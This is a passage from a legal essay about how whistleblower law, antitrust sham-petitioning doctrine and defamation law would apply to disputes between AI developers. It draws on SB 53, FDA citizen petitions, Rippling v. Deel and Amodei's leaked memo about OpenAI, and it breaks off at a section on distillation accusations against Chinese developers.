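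SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, fills part of the gap for some employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended clear whistleblower protections a few months before the law passed. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it, every month, what they are doing about the report.

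SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law forbids it, whereas the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law. But SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who found a document revealing such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to government agencies. SB 53 does not list journalists or competitors among those who can receive a protected report.

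Article 5 of the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive doesn't limit protection to listed recipients. It requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim if the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It also protects freedom of expression, including that of the media. The public-interest exception covers acquiring and using a secret as well as disclosing it, so a competitor could in theory invoke it. But the competitor would have to convince a court that it had acted to protect the public, which would be difficult if an internal memo discussed winning A's customers. The European rule is more favorable to an employee who goes to a newspaper, but the American rule makes it clearer in advance which disclosures are safe.

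### How the immunity failed Timothy Loftus

The American rule is less certain than it looks. In 2016 Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an American insurance company. Company lawyers interviewed him for an internal inquiry into how Unum handled claims. Security cameras later recorded him carrying documents out of the office, and Unum sued him for taking trade secrets. Loftus asked the court to dismiss the case, saying he had given the documents to his lawyer to report unlawful conduct, which section 1833(b) allows.

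The judge refused because he treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to support with facts, and the record did not yet contain any. The court did not know what the documents contained, whether Loftus had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus had not filed a lawsuit of his own that might have shown what he was investigating. The judge also ordered him to surrender the documents while the case continued.

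The immunity can still protect employees after Unum v. Loftus, since Loftus might have been able to prove his defence later and other courts need not follow a single trial judge. But an employee who does what Congress allowed may still have to pay a lawyer to defend her for months. Her position is better if she takes only the documents she needs, gives them to a lawyer straight away, and has the lawyer write down what violation they suspect. She could then give a judge most of the facts that Loftus could not.

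### One document and four recipients

Suppose the engineer at developer A works on its risk team in California. She has a four-page record showing that A released its latest model without running the biological-weapons test it had promised in its safety framework. The record also contains the methods and results of the tests A did run, so part of it is probably a trade secret.

She sends it in confidence to California's attorney general. The federal immunity applies because skipping the test may have broken SB 53, which also forbids A from punishing her. She still runs some risk if she got the record from files she wasn't allowed to open. The attorney general's office does nothing wrong by receiving it, but must keep the secret parts confidential. This route is the safest for her and the most useful to the public, since the office can ask for the rest of A's test records.

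If she gives the record to her own lawyer, the federal immunity applies again, although she may have to prove her purpose, as Loftus did. SB 53 does not mention lawyers, but the lawyer can pass the record to the attorney general for her. The lawyer faces little legal risk as long as he keeps it confidential and uses it to investigate or report the breach. He would lose that protection if he offered it to a newspaper or to developer B.

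Going to a journalist is much riskier for her. Neither section 1833(b) nor SB 53 covers that disclosure, so A could dismiss her and sue her over both the secret and her contract. The journalist faces less legal risk than she does. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in recording it. The court expressly left open whether the same reasoning would cover trade secrets. A journalist who urges her to copy more files would be in a weaker position than one who receives the record unasked in the post. In the EU, Article 5 might protect both her and the journalist.

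Developer B is the worst recipient of the record for everyone except perhaps B's product team. The engineer has no immunity, and if B offers her a job at about the same time, A will say that she sold the record. Prosecutors could charge her with stealing a trade secret, which carries up to ten years in prison, if they could prove that she meant to benefit someone other than A and knew she would harm A. B is liable if it asked for the record, and may be liable even if it didn't, since anyone there who opens a confidential document from a competitor's employee has reason to know that the employee should not have sent it. A court could order B to stop using the record and pay damages, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages if B acted wilfully and maliciously.

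B cannot easily repair the mistake by forwarding the record to the attorney general. B has already acquired it, and as a company it cannot claim an immunity that Congress gave to individuals. A judge might well be lenient with a company that forwarded the record at once and kept no copy, but no court seems to have decided this. The evidence would also be weaker, because A would say that B had chosen the pages. B would do better to refuse the record unread and tell the engineer to find an independent lawyer. The attorney general would then receive it from someone who knows how A made it and can say what is missing. A neutral intake body would give the engineer another place to go.

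## Complaints to regulators about a rival: railroads, drug makers and the sham exception

Under American antitrust law, a company is almost entirely free to complain to the government about a competitor, even if it hopes to ruin that competitor. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.*, a case about freight in Pennsylvania. Drug makers have since exploited this freedom.

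### The railroads and the truckers

Railroads had little competition for long-distance heavy freight until trucking grew in the 1920s. By around 1950 both industries saw their competition as a matter of survival. A group of eastern railroads hired a public-relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign for tighter weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement against overloaded ones. Byoir wrote much of the material and the railroads paid for it, but it appeared as the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups.

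Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued the railroads for conspiring to monopolise freight. They said the campaign had persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and that they had deceived officials about who was speaking. He did not find that any particular statement was false, but wrote that the railroads took "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it by emphasis and repetition. The truckers had also used fronts, for instance by getting people from other industries to contact legislators without mentioning the truckers, but the judge excused this as self-defence.

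The Supreme Court reversed his judgment against the railroads. It reasoned that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, is aimed at private arrangements such as price-fixing and boycotts. If a legislature passes a law that restrains trade, the restraint is the government's decision. Officials also cannot represent people who are not free to tell them what they want. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and the Court would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to infringe it.

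The railroads' motive made no difference to the Court, which observed that people who hope for a personal advantage probably provide "much of the information upon which governments must act". If the law silenced everyone with a financial interest, officials would lose a valuable source of information, and people would lose the right to petition when it mattered most to them. This is a strong argument for listening to rival AI developers, but it does not settle how much officials should believe them.

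Every public-relations firm that the railroads interviewed had offered to hide the railroads' role behind independent groups. The Court agreed that this tactic fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but held that it was "legally irrelevant" under the Sherman Act. The same reasoning would probably protect Meta's campaign against TikTok from antitrust liability insofar as it was aimed at lawmakers. It applies less clearly to Facebook's 2011 pitch about Google, because that was aimed mainly at newspaper readers.

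In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), the Court applied the rule to a union and large coal companies that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage at companies selling coal to a government power agency. The higher wage would have made it harder for small mines to compete. Lawyers call this protection the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, after the two cases.

### When a complaint loses its protection

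In Noerr, the Court left room for an exception where a campaign supposedly aimed at getting government action is "a mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business. *Sham petitioning* means using a lawsuit or regulatory complaint to harm a competitor through the process itself, whatever its outcome.

In the next important case, California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited (1972), one group of trucking companies accused another of agreeing to oppose its applications for operating rights before agencies and courts, through rehearings and appeals, regardless of merit. A trucker cannot carry freight without operating rights, so the delay hurts it even if it eventually wins. The Supreme Court accepted that the right to petition covers agencies and courts, but let the case go ahead because that right did not protect a joint scheme to deny competitors meaningful access to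 those agencies and courts.

The current test for a sham comes from the Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A resort hotel rented videodiscs to its guests and hoped to sell players to other hotels. Columbia and seven other film studios sued it for copyright infringement, and the hotel replied that their lawsuit was a sham. The studios lost the copyright case, but the Court still protected them because they had good grounds to sue.

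Under this test, a judge first asks whether the lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win. This depends on whether the company had probable cause to sue, as the Tenth Circuit's *Cardtoons, L.C* (1999) explains. The judge considers motive only if the lawsuit was baseless, and then asks whether the company wanted to hurt a competitor through the litigation process rather than its result. A reasonable lawsuit is not a sham, even if the company wrote an internal memo about crushing the competitor.

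Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in *Professional Real Estate Investors* but thought this definition of baselessness too narrow, because a company might realistically expect some success from a lawsuit that was still unreasonable to bring. For example, an AI developer could spend millions proving that a rival had published a required report one day late.

The test also works badly when a company files dozens of complaints automatically, since a few may turn out to have merit. Some federal appeals courts therefore judge such a series as a whole. In USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council (1994), the Ninth Circuit asked whether unions had a policy of suing to harass, without regard to merit. The unions had won 15 of their 29 lawsuits, which was enough to clear them. The First Circuit took a stricter view in 2017, holding that a company's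 two dozen filings could not together be a sham because none was baseless.

The law on lying is less settled. The Supreme Court tolerated the railroads' deception because they were engaged in politics, but in 1972 it said it would not tolerate misrepresentations to a body that decides individual cases. Several lower courts remove the protection only if the lie concerns the core of the case. A developer that got a date wrong in an otherwise sound complaint would probably keep the protection.

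Proving that a complaint was a sham only removes the immunity. The victim must still prove every other part of an antitrust violation, including harm to competition.

### Why a losing complaint can pay

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might want to use a process in this way. A company can gain an advantage by making its competitors' business more expensive instead of improving its own. If it tries to bankrupt a competitor by selling below cost, it loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. If the competitor has to charge more or sell less, the company can raise its own prices or take some of the competitor's customers.

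Suppose developer A is about to release a model that will earn it $1 million a day and reduce developer B's profit by $400,000 a day. B spends $500,000 on a regulatory complaint that has no chance of succeeding. A postpones the release for ten days while it responds, and spends $1 million on lawyers. The complaint has cost A $11 million. The delay saves B $4 million in profit, so B is $3.5 million better off after its expenses, even though the regulator rejected the complaint.

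B profits only if a delay is reasonably likely, because its gain comes from A's customers who stay with B during the delay. If only one such complaint in ten held up a release, and for ten days, B would spend $500,000 per complaint to gain $400,000 on average, so it would do better not to complain. A regulator can therefore make many baseless complaints unprofitable, without punishing anyone, by letting the release go ahead while it investigates. That decision is much harder when the complaint is about biological weapons than when it is about paperwork.

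### Drug makers' petitions

Brand-name drug makers have a similar incentive, often with more money at stake. Anyone can file a *citizen petition* asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from an action, and the agency has to address the petition's merits. A brand-name company may argue that a generic copy needs more testing because the body may not absorb it at the same rate as the original. The company may be right, but a brand-name drug loses between 45% and 90% of its market share in the first year of generic competition, so each day of delay is valuable to the company.

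Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* (2016) examined the 124 petitions filed from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act on a pending generic application. Brand-name companies filed about nine in ten. Among the FDA's 109 decisions on the substance, they counted 100 denials and nine grants, a denial rate of 92%. Carrier's earlier study of petitions from 2001 to 2010 found a rate of 81%.

The 92% denial rate depends partly on how the authors treated 23 split decisions, in which the FDA granted one part of a petition and denied another. They read each decision and counted 17 as denials and six as grants. Allergan, for example, wanted the FDA to require more testing of generic versions of its eye medicine Restasis. The FDA refused, but agreed to disclose which test methods it would accept. The authors reasonably called that a denial. With the split decisions counted separately, the FDA denied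 76% of the petitions outright and granted only three in full.

The FDA's own count is similar. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions resolved between 2008 and September 2023. The agency denied 71% of them, granted 4% and partly granted 22%. Companies withdrew the rest.

The timing of the petitions looks suspicious. Carrier and Minniti found that 39% arrived within six months of the expiry of a patent or other legal protection, and the FDA granted only 2% of those. Bayer filed one about Mirena, its contraceptive device, a day before a patent expired. Teva filed eight to delay generic versions of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug. In *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, Carrier (2018) counted 24 from Shire ViroPharma about one drug for a dangerous gut infection.

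Some of this has an innocent explanation. These petitions concern generic applications that are already pending, and generic makers plan their applications around the same expiry dates. The study also used several dates for each drug, so a petition about a drug with many patents would often fall near an expiry date by chance. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* describes a separate study of 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012, in which 38% arrived in the last year before the FDA approved the generic. The researchers suspected deliberate delay but accepted that some companies might have learned of a problem late. They also noted the FDA's statement that many petitions contained data that had already been available to the petitioner.

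It is also unclear how much delay the petitions caused. The FDA reported that nine petitions delayed ten approvals between 2008 and 2015. Carrier and Minniti think the agency defines delay too narrowly. They found that it approved six generics on the same day it resolved a petition against them, and another 17 in the same month. The FDA may have been waiting to resolve the petitions first, or it may have finished both reviews at about the same time.

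### What a high denial rate proves

The denial rate shows that these petitions seldom persuaded the FDA, but the companies may still have believed what they wrote. The film studios, for example, had good reason to bring their copyright case even though they lost it.

The FDA can also agree that there is a problem but reject the proposed solution. In 2011, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark asked the agency to limit impurities in oxycodone painkillers that might damage DNA, and to require extra tests of whether the impurities increased over time. The FDA accepted the limits but refused to require the tests. Carrier and Minniti counted this as a grant, but a request that raised the same concern and asked only for the tests would have been denied.

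A company that knows petitions rarely succeed may still file one in the hope of winning, rather than for the delay. If a successful petition would keep a generic off the market for a year and that year is worth $300 million, an 8% chance of success is worth $24 million. That is probably far more than the petition costs, so a company that cared only about the FDA's decision would still file.

It would help to know how often the FDA rejects petitions from people with nothing to gain, but Carrier and Minniti list only ten filers other than brand-name companies. Some of those were generic makers trying to keep out other generic makers.

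A company's own conduct is much better evidence of bad faith. Examples include holding the relevant data for years and petitioning the day before its patent expires, or repeating an argument that the FDA has already rejected. The 92% figure is a base rate for one kind of petition, and the FDA can reasonably use it to decide how much effort to put into a first reading. Nobody has a comparable figure for complaints between AI developers.

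### What Congress and the FDA did about it

Congress tried to remove the reward in 2007. Under section 505(q) of the federal drug law, the FDA may not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The petitioner must certify that it did not deliberately delay filing, and the agency must answer within 150 days (originally 180). The FDA can also summarily reject a petition that was filed mainly to cause delay and raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face, but as of 2016 it had never done so.

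Because of the deadline, the FDA has to answer these petitions ahead of other work, including drug safety petitions that have none. A company's complaint about a competitor can therefore delay the answer to a doctor worried about a drug already on sale.

In 2018 the FDA drafted guidance on how to recognise a petition meant to delay. *FTC Backs FDA Draft Guidance* (Brennan, 2018) lists signs such as filing shortly before a patent expires, repeating an earlier petition, or offering no data for a scientific claim. When it issued the final version in 2019, the FDA said it would identify such petitions in its reports to Congress and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* records one referral in the 2022 fiscal year and none in 2023.

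These petitions have become rare. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal 2017 and three in fiscal 2023, when no petition delayed an approval. The agency thinks the guidance may have contributed to the decline but is unsure whether the decline will last. The number first fell sharply in the year after the draft guidance appeared, which fits that explanation, but companies may also have found other ways to slow their competitors. As of July 2026, the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* listed no figures after 2023.

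The FTC has had less success in court. It sued Shire ViroPharma in 2017 over the company's petitions, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in 2019 because the campaign had ended long before the lawsuit and the FTC had not shown that the company was about to start again. The Stop STALLING Act, a Senate bill introduced in March 2025, would make submitting an objectively baseless petition to the FDA an unfair method of competition, according to CongressDocket's *Stop STALLING Act* (2025). A committee approved the bill that April, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

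### A complaint under California's AI law

Suppose B tells California's attorney general that A broke SB 53 by releasing a model without the biological-weapons test that A's framework promised. B also hopes the news will spoil A's share sale and says so in internal e-mails. A sues B for sham petitioning.

In the first version, B attaches A's framework, which promises the test for every model, and the safety report A published with the model, which gives results for several other tests but not this one. B also attaches a signed statement from a former engineer at A, prepared with her own lawyer, that nobody ran the test. A reasonable company could expect the attorney general to act on this evidence, so the complaint is not baseless and A loses. A would lose even if it later found the missing results in its files, and no judge would need to weigh B's e-mails.

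In the second version, B has no documents and says only that A released the model too soon after finishing it to have done the test properly. A might work faster than B, or might have started testing before it finished the model. Still, a court could well find this enough to justify asking for an investigation, because only the attorney general can demand A's records. B would face serious legal risk if it had invented the story, or had seen published results of the test and left them out. A judge could then read the e-mails, and would also want to know whether B had sent the same complaint again after the attorney general rejected it, or had urged A's customers not to sign anything until the investigation was over.

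A court might not use the 1993 test, because the Supreme Court wrote it for lawsuits. Asking an official to enforce the law is closer to what the railroads did, and in 1982 the Ninth Circuit extended Noerr's protection to IBM after it reported a suspected theft of its trade secrets to the police. A court would probably treat the letters that Meta and OpenAI sent to attorneys general similarly.

B also has less to gain than a drug maker. The FDA must approve a generic before anyone can sell it, but SB 53 does not require the state to approve a model before its release, so a complaint does not delay the release by itself. It can cost A legal fees and, if B publicises it, worry A's customers and investors. If the attorney general's office keeps the complaint confidential while it checks the facts, and B says nothing in public, B loses most of the commercial benefit.

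Even if B is immune from antitrust liability, other laws still apply. A could sue it for defamation over what it told reporters, or for misappropriating trade secrets if it attached stolen documents to its complaint. A knowing lie to a federal agency about a material fact can be a crime. Legislators can also require lobbyists to disclose who pays them, despite Noerr. The Supreme Court upheld a federal law of that kind in 1954, seven years before it ruled for the railroads. A company that hides behind a civic group can therefore be immune from antitrust liability and still break a disclosure law.

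## Defamation and disparagement: Rippling v. Deel and the AI developers

Antitrust law seldom stops a company from complaining to officials about a competitor, but the competitor can still sue over false statements to customers, reporters or the public. Rippling and Deel, which both sell payroll and human-resources software, have been in court over such accusations since 2025. Rippling says Deel ran a spy in Rippling's Dublin office, and Deel says this claim is part of a smear campaign.

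### How Rippling identified the alleged spy

Rippling sued Deel in federal court in San Francisco in March 2025. It alleged that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager, to pass on confidential information, and that a decoy had exposed him. Rippling had sent senior people at Deel and their outside lawyers a letter that mentioned "d-defectors", a supposed channel in Rippling's Slack messaging system that CTech describes as nonexistent. The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a “growth hack”* reproduces Rippling's account that only its investigators and the letter's recipients knew the name. O'Brien searched for it within hours.

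O'Brien had no ordinary reason to look for that name, so his search is strong evidence that someone who had read the letter told him about it, directly or through others. Rippling claimed that the search proved this "beyond any doubt", which is a little too strong, because the inference depends on Rippling's own logs and its own account of who knew. The decoy also could not show whether Deel was paying him.

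O'Brien supplied that part himself in an affidavit, a sworn written statement, which he filed in Ireland's High Court on 1 April. He said he had been thinking of leaving Rippling in September 2024 when Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, "had an idea". According to the passages in Newcomer's *Alleged Deel Spy Confesses to Coordinating with Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz*, Bouaziz suggested that he stay and become a spy, and mentioned James Bond. Reuters gives his pay as about 5,000 euros a month, and CTech as $6,000, mostly in cryptocurrency. O'Brien wrote that Bouaziz told him which terms to search for on Slack. Deel denies the allegations.

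O'Brien attached records of cryptocurrency transactions to his affidavit. These matter more than the remark about James Bond because an investigator may be able to trace the payments without relying on O'Brien's word.

### What Rippling gave its witness

Rippling had sued O'Brien in Ireland too. The Irish Times' *Deel executives can be removed as defendants in espionage case* (2026) reports that he and Rippling reached a cooperation agreement on 27 March 2025, five days before he filed the affidavit, and that Rippling formally dropped its claims against him in August. He therefore had a strong reason to give an account favorable to Rippling.

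Deel calls him "a paid witness" and complained to CTech that Rippling had handed over only heavily redacted versions of its agreements with him. In March 2026, an Irish judge, Mark Sanfey, let Deel's lawyers inspect the agreement that ended his employment, on condition that they not show it to Deel. What he received from Rippling, beyond an end to the lawsuit, does not appear to be public.

O'Brien's story could still be true despite this. Prosecutors often rely on accomplices who have made a deal, and juries hear about the deal. But Rippling's case is strongest where it doesn't depend on his word, as with the payment records and the search for the decoy.

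### Deel's countersuit

Deel sued Rippling in Delaware on 25 April 2025 for defamation and deceptive trade practices. Deel said that Rippling had pressured O'Brien into telling an "implausible" story, and that he was really a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's accounting (Claims Journal, 2025). Deel also asked the San Francisco court to dismiss Rippling's suit, arguing that Rippling wanted to distract from leaked documents that purported to show Rippling had facilitated payments to sanctioned jurisdictions, including Russia (Bloomberg Law, *Deel Says Rippling Suit Based on Whistleblower Activity*, 2025).

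O'Brien could have been both a whistleblower and a spy, since an employee can have honest concerns about his employer's accounts and still sell its customer lists. But if the payment records are genuine, whistleblowing would not explain why a competitor paid him monthly.

Deel soon widened its complaint to allege that Rippling had fed "false and misleading claims" about it to journalists and to regulators across the US. *Now Deel is accusing Rippling of spying by ‘impersonating’ a customer* connects this allegation to events in 2023, when Business Insider investigated how Deel classified workers and then-Representative Adam Schiff publicly asked the Department of Labor to investigate. Deel denied wrongdoing and said that a discussion with Schiff had settled the matter. Even if Rippling did prompt the article or Schiff's request, Deel would still have to show that the claims about its workers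 were false.

Deel also alleged spying, saying that someone from Rippling had used a false identity to get into Deel's customer platform and copied product information for six months (CTech's *Whatever means necessary*). In its amended complaint, filed in June, Rippling accused Deel of targeting four other competitors, only one of which it named, and referred to a "criminal syndicate" (Axios' *Deel and Rippling's espionage fight keeps escalating*, 2025).

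Runlayer, a software company, has since used an insider's message against Rippling itself. In July 2026 it announced that it was suing Rippling for copying its product, and quoted a text that someone inside Rippling had sent to Runlayer's chief executive, describing a project to build "essentially a clone" (Runlayer, 2026).

### Where the cases stand

No court has decided whether Deel spied on Rippling or whether Rippling lied about it. In February 2026, Judge Charles Breyer let Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims go ahead because its allegations, if true, would support them. In March, Judge Sanfey removed Bouaziz and two other Deel executives from the Irish case. Rippling had added them after settling with O'Brien, so no remaining dispute with him required their presence. Deel is still a defendant in that case.

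In the most recent ruling, on 25 September 2026, Breyer refused to bar O'Brien's testimony. Deel had asked him to do so because O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests, partly on the ground that he might incriminate himself. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Breyer faulted Deel for avoiding efforts to resolve the dispute and turning down assurances from O'Brien's lawyer. Breyer also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, so the public may never learn how they end. But he let Deel pursue some of its 32 claims that Rippling had misled clients through false advertising.

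The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that federal prosecutors were also conducting a criminal investigation and had sent grand-jury subpoenas about the alleged spying. Deel said it was not aware of any criminal investigation (CTech's *Justice Department opens criminal investigation into Deel over espionage allegations*). Prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges.

### What the plaintiff must prove

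*Defamation* is a false statement of fact about someone, made to a third person, that harms the subject's reputation. The plaintiff must also show that the speaker was at fault, and for a private person, carelessness is usually enough. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The Supreme Court created this standard for public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) and soon extended it to public figures. Spite is neither necessary nor sufficient, so an executive who detests a competitor but sincerely believes an accusation against it does not meet the standard.

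Altman, Amodei and Musk are clearly public figures. A court would probably treat their companies the same way, at least in a dispute about AI safety.

*Trade libel* concerns a company's products or services rather than its character. In California, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it caused a specific financial loss. A general fall in sales is usually not enough. If developer B tells people that developer A's model leaks medical records, A has to show a loss such as a hospital cancelling its contract because of what B said.

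The third claim is *false advertising* under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. A company can sue over a false or misleading statement about its products, services or commercial activities if the statement is likely to deceive customers, matters to their decision to buy, and harms the company's sales or goodwill. The company does not have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, so B can be liable for an honest mistake.

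But section 43(a) applies only to "commercial advertising or promotion". Courts generally ask whether the speaker was trying to persuade customers to buy its own products, and whether the statement reached enough of the relevant customers. An advertisement plainly qualifies, and a slide that B's sales team shows to most of the large banks shopping for an AI model probably does too. A remark to one bank usually does not, and an interview about the dangers of AI would rarely qualify, even if some of A's customers read it.

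### Opinions and court papers

All three claims require a statement of fact. "A is careless" is usually an opinion, while "A did not run the test" is a statement of fact because records could disprove it. Adding "in my opinion" to the second sentence does not protect B. The Supreme Court said in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990) that an opinion can imply a false statement of fact, and gave the example of calling someone a liar. A speaker who accurately states the facts behind an opinion is much safer, because readers can then judge the opinion for themselves.

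Companies have almost absolute protection from defamation claims over what they write in court papers, if it is relevant to the case. Rippling could refer to a "criminal syndicate" in its complaint with little risk of a defamation judgment, even if it loses the case. In California, a company is also protected when it accurately tells a journalist what its complaint alleges, but it loses that protection if it adds new accusations or presents the allegations as established facts.

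Sales staff should be especially careful when discussing a pending lawsuit with customers. In a patent case summarised by the US District Court for the District of Delaware, the software company Apollo accused its competitor ZoomInfo of citing the litigation to discourage potential customers. Apollo claims that customers gave the lawsuit as a reason for not buying.

### California's early exit from speech cases

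Even a weak defamation suit can cost a critic a lot in legal fees. California was the first of 39 states to pass an *anti-SLAPP* law to counter such suits (SLAPP is short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). The defendant must first show that the suit arises from protected activity, such as speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show, early in the case, that it will probably win. If it cannot, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

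Warnings about bad products can count as speech on a public issue. In *Crittendon v. Muldrow* (2023), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited earlier rulings that protect warnings about fraudulent or deceptive businesses if the warnings come with information that helps consumers. A warning that a developer had skipped a safety test on an AI model would probably qualify too.

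The legislature later excluded some statements by businesses about their competitors from the anti-SLAPP law. A company that sells goods or services cannot use the law to defend a factual statement about its own or a competitor's business if it made the statement to promote its sales and aimed it at customers or people likely to influence them. The company loses only the chance to have the case dismissed early under that law, and the plaintiff must still prove its case as in any other lawsuit. The anti-SLAPP law also doesn't apply to federal claims in federal court, including those under the Lanham Act.

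Rippling's chief executive, Parker Conrad, faced a similar dispute in 2015, when the payroll company ADP sued Zenefits, which he then ran, over what ADP called "a public campaign of false statements". Zenefits relied on a California statute that Fortune (2015) described as a defence against companies that use defamation suits to shut down smaller competitors.

### "Straight up lies"

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon said it planned to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Within hours Amodei wrote a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He guessed that safeguards of the kind OpenAI had accepted were "maybe 20% real and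 80% safety theater".

The memo leaked on 4 March. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'* applies the phrase to OpenAI's statements about the agreement.

The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone. He wrote that the memo was out of date, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that Anthropic had not leaked it. He did not say whether he still thought Altman had lied.

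OpenAI does not appear to have sued, and it would probably have lost. An accusation of lying can be a statement of fact, since a court could compare what Altman said with the contract and ask what he knew. But Amodei also explained at length why he thought the contract's safeguards were weak, so a court could read the phrase as an angry summary of a dispute over wording. As a public figure, Altman would have to prove actual malice. The apology helps Altman less than it seems to, because Amodei wrote in anger within hours of bad news and may have believed what he wrote.

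The other two claims would be even harder to win. A memo to Anthropic's staff is not advertising, and OpenAI would struggle to name a customer it had lost, since several government agencies were switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. Amodei was not addressing customers, so the exclusion for statements about competitors probably would not apply. Anthropic could therefore have tried to end a California defamation claim early and recover its costs.

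OpenAI's contract let the military use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". On 2 March, before Amodei's memo leaked, OpenAI added language prohibiting the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment and Altman's concession support Amodei's complaint that the first version was too loose, but not his charge that Altman lied about it.

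His technical argument deserved more attention than his insults. He wrote that a model's refusals are unreliable because it cannot determine whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. An independent engineer could examine that claim without judging Altman's honesty.

### A dated claim about a skipped test

Suppose developer B writes on its blog that developer A released its latest model on 3 March without running the biological-weapons test it had promised in its safety framework. This is a statement of fact, and A has no case if it is true. Because the subject is of public concern, A would generally have to prove the statement false, and B could demand A's test records during the lawsuit. A developer that skipped the test therefore has good reason not to sue.

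If the statement is false, the outcome depends on what B knew and where it made the statement. B has a good defence to a defamation claim if it relied on a signed statement from a former engineer at A and had no serious doubts about her account. Using the same sentence in a sales presentation is much riskier, because A could sue for false advertising without proving that B had any doubts. Even the blog post could count as promotion if it ended by inviting A's customers to switch. California law would protect the sentence from a defamation claim in most circumstances if B included it in a complaint to the state's attorney general.

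B's lawyers would probably prefer that B say publicly only that A is careless about safety. That claim carries less legal risk, but it gives an investigator nothing to check. B can avoid this problem by giving the attorney general the date and name of the test and saying nothing publicly until someone has seen the records.

Neither Musk's suit over OpenAI's restructuring nor xAI's trade-secret suit produced a judgment for defamation, trade libel or false advertising. It is unclear whether any AI developer has won such a claim against another.

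### Reposting an anonymous insider

Under the traditional rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as responsible for it as the person who first made it. Writing "according to an insider" is no defence, and it may even help the plaintiff. In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Supreme Court said that a speaker will find it hard to claim good faith if a story rests wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call.

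Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) creates a large exception for the internet. Under it, neither a provider nor a user of an online service counts as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006), the California Supreme Court applied this to a woman who had reposted another person's article. If an anonymous account on X claims that A skipped its test and B reposts the claim without comment, B is probably immune in California, even if it didn't check the claim.

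Section 230 immunity does not cover anything B adds. If B writes "we have heard the same from people at A", that is B's own statement, and B could be liable if it is false. B could also lose the immunity if it helped to write the post. Section 230 does not apply if B reads the claim to a reporter over the telephone. English law has no equally broad protection for people who repost.

An engineer at B who reposts the claim from her personal account has the same immunity as the company. But readers who know where she works may assume she has some reason to believe it.

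## Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of copying their models

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of copying their models. They didn't need an insider because they relied on records of how customers had used their services, which they were largely free to show to anyone. But those records cover only what passed through their own computers, and some of the conduct they alleged would have taken place on computers belonging to others.

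In *distillation*, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Most companies that sell access to a leading model forbid outsiders to distil it, as Liu (2026) notes in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

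### OpenAI's memo to Congress

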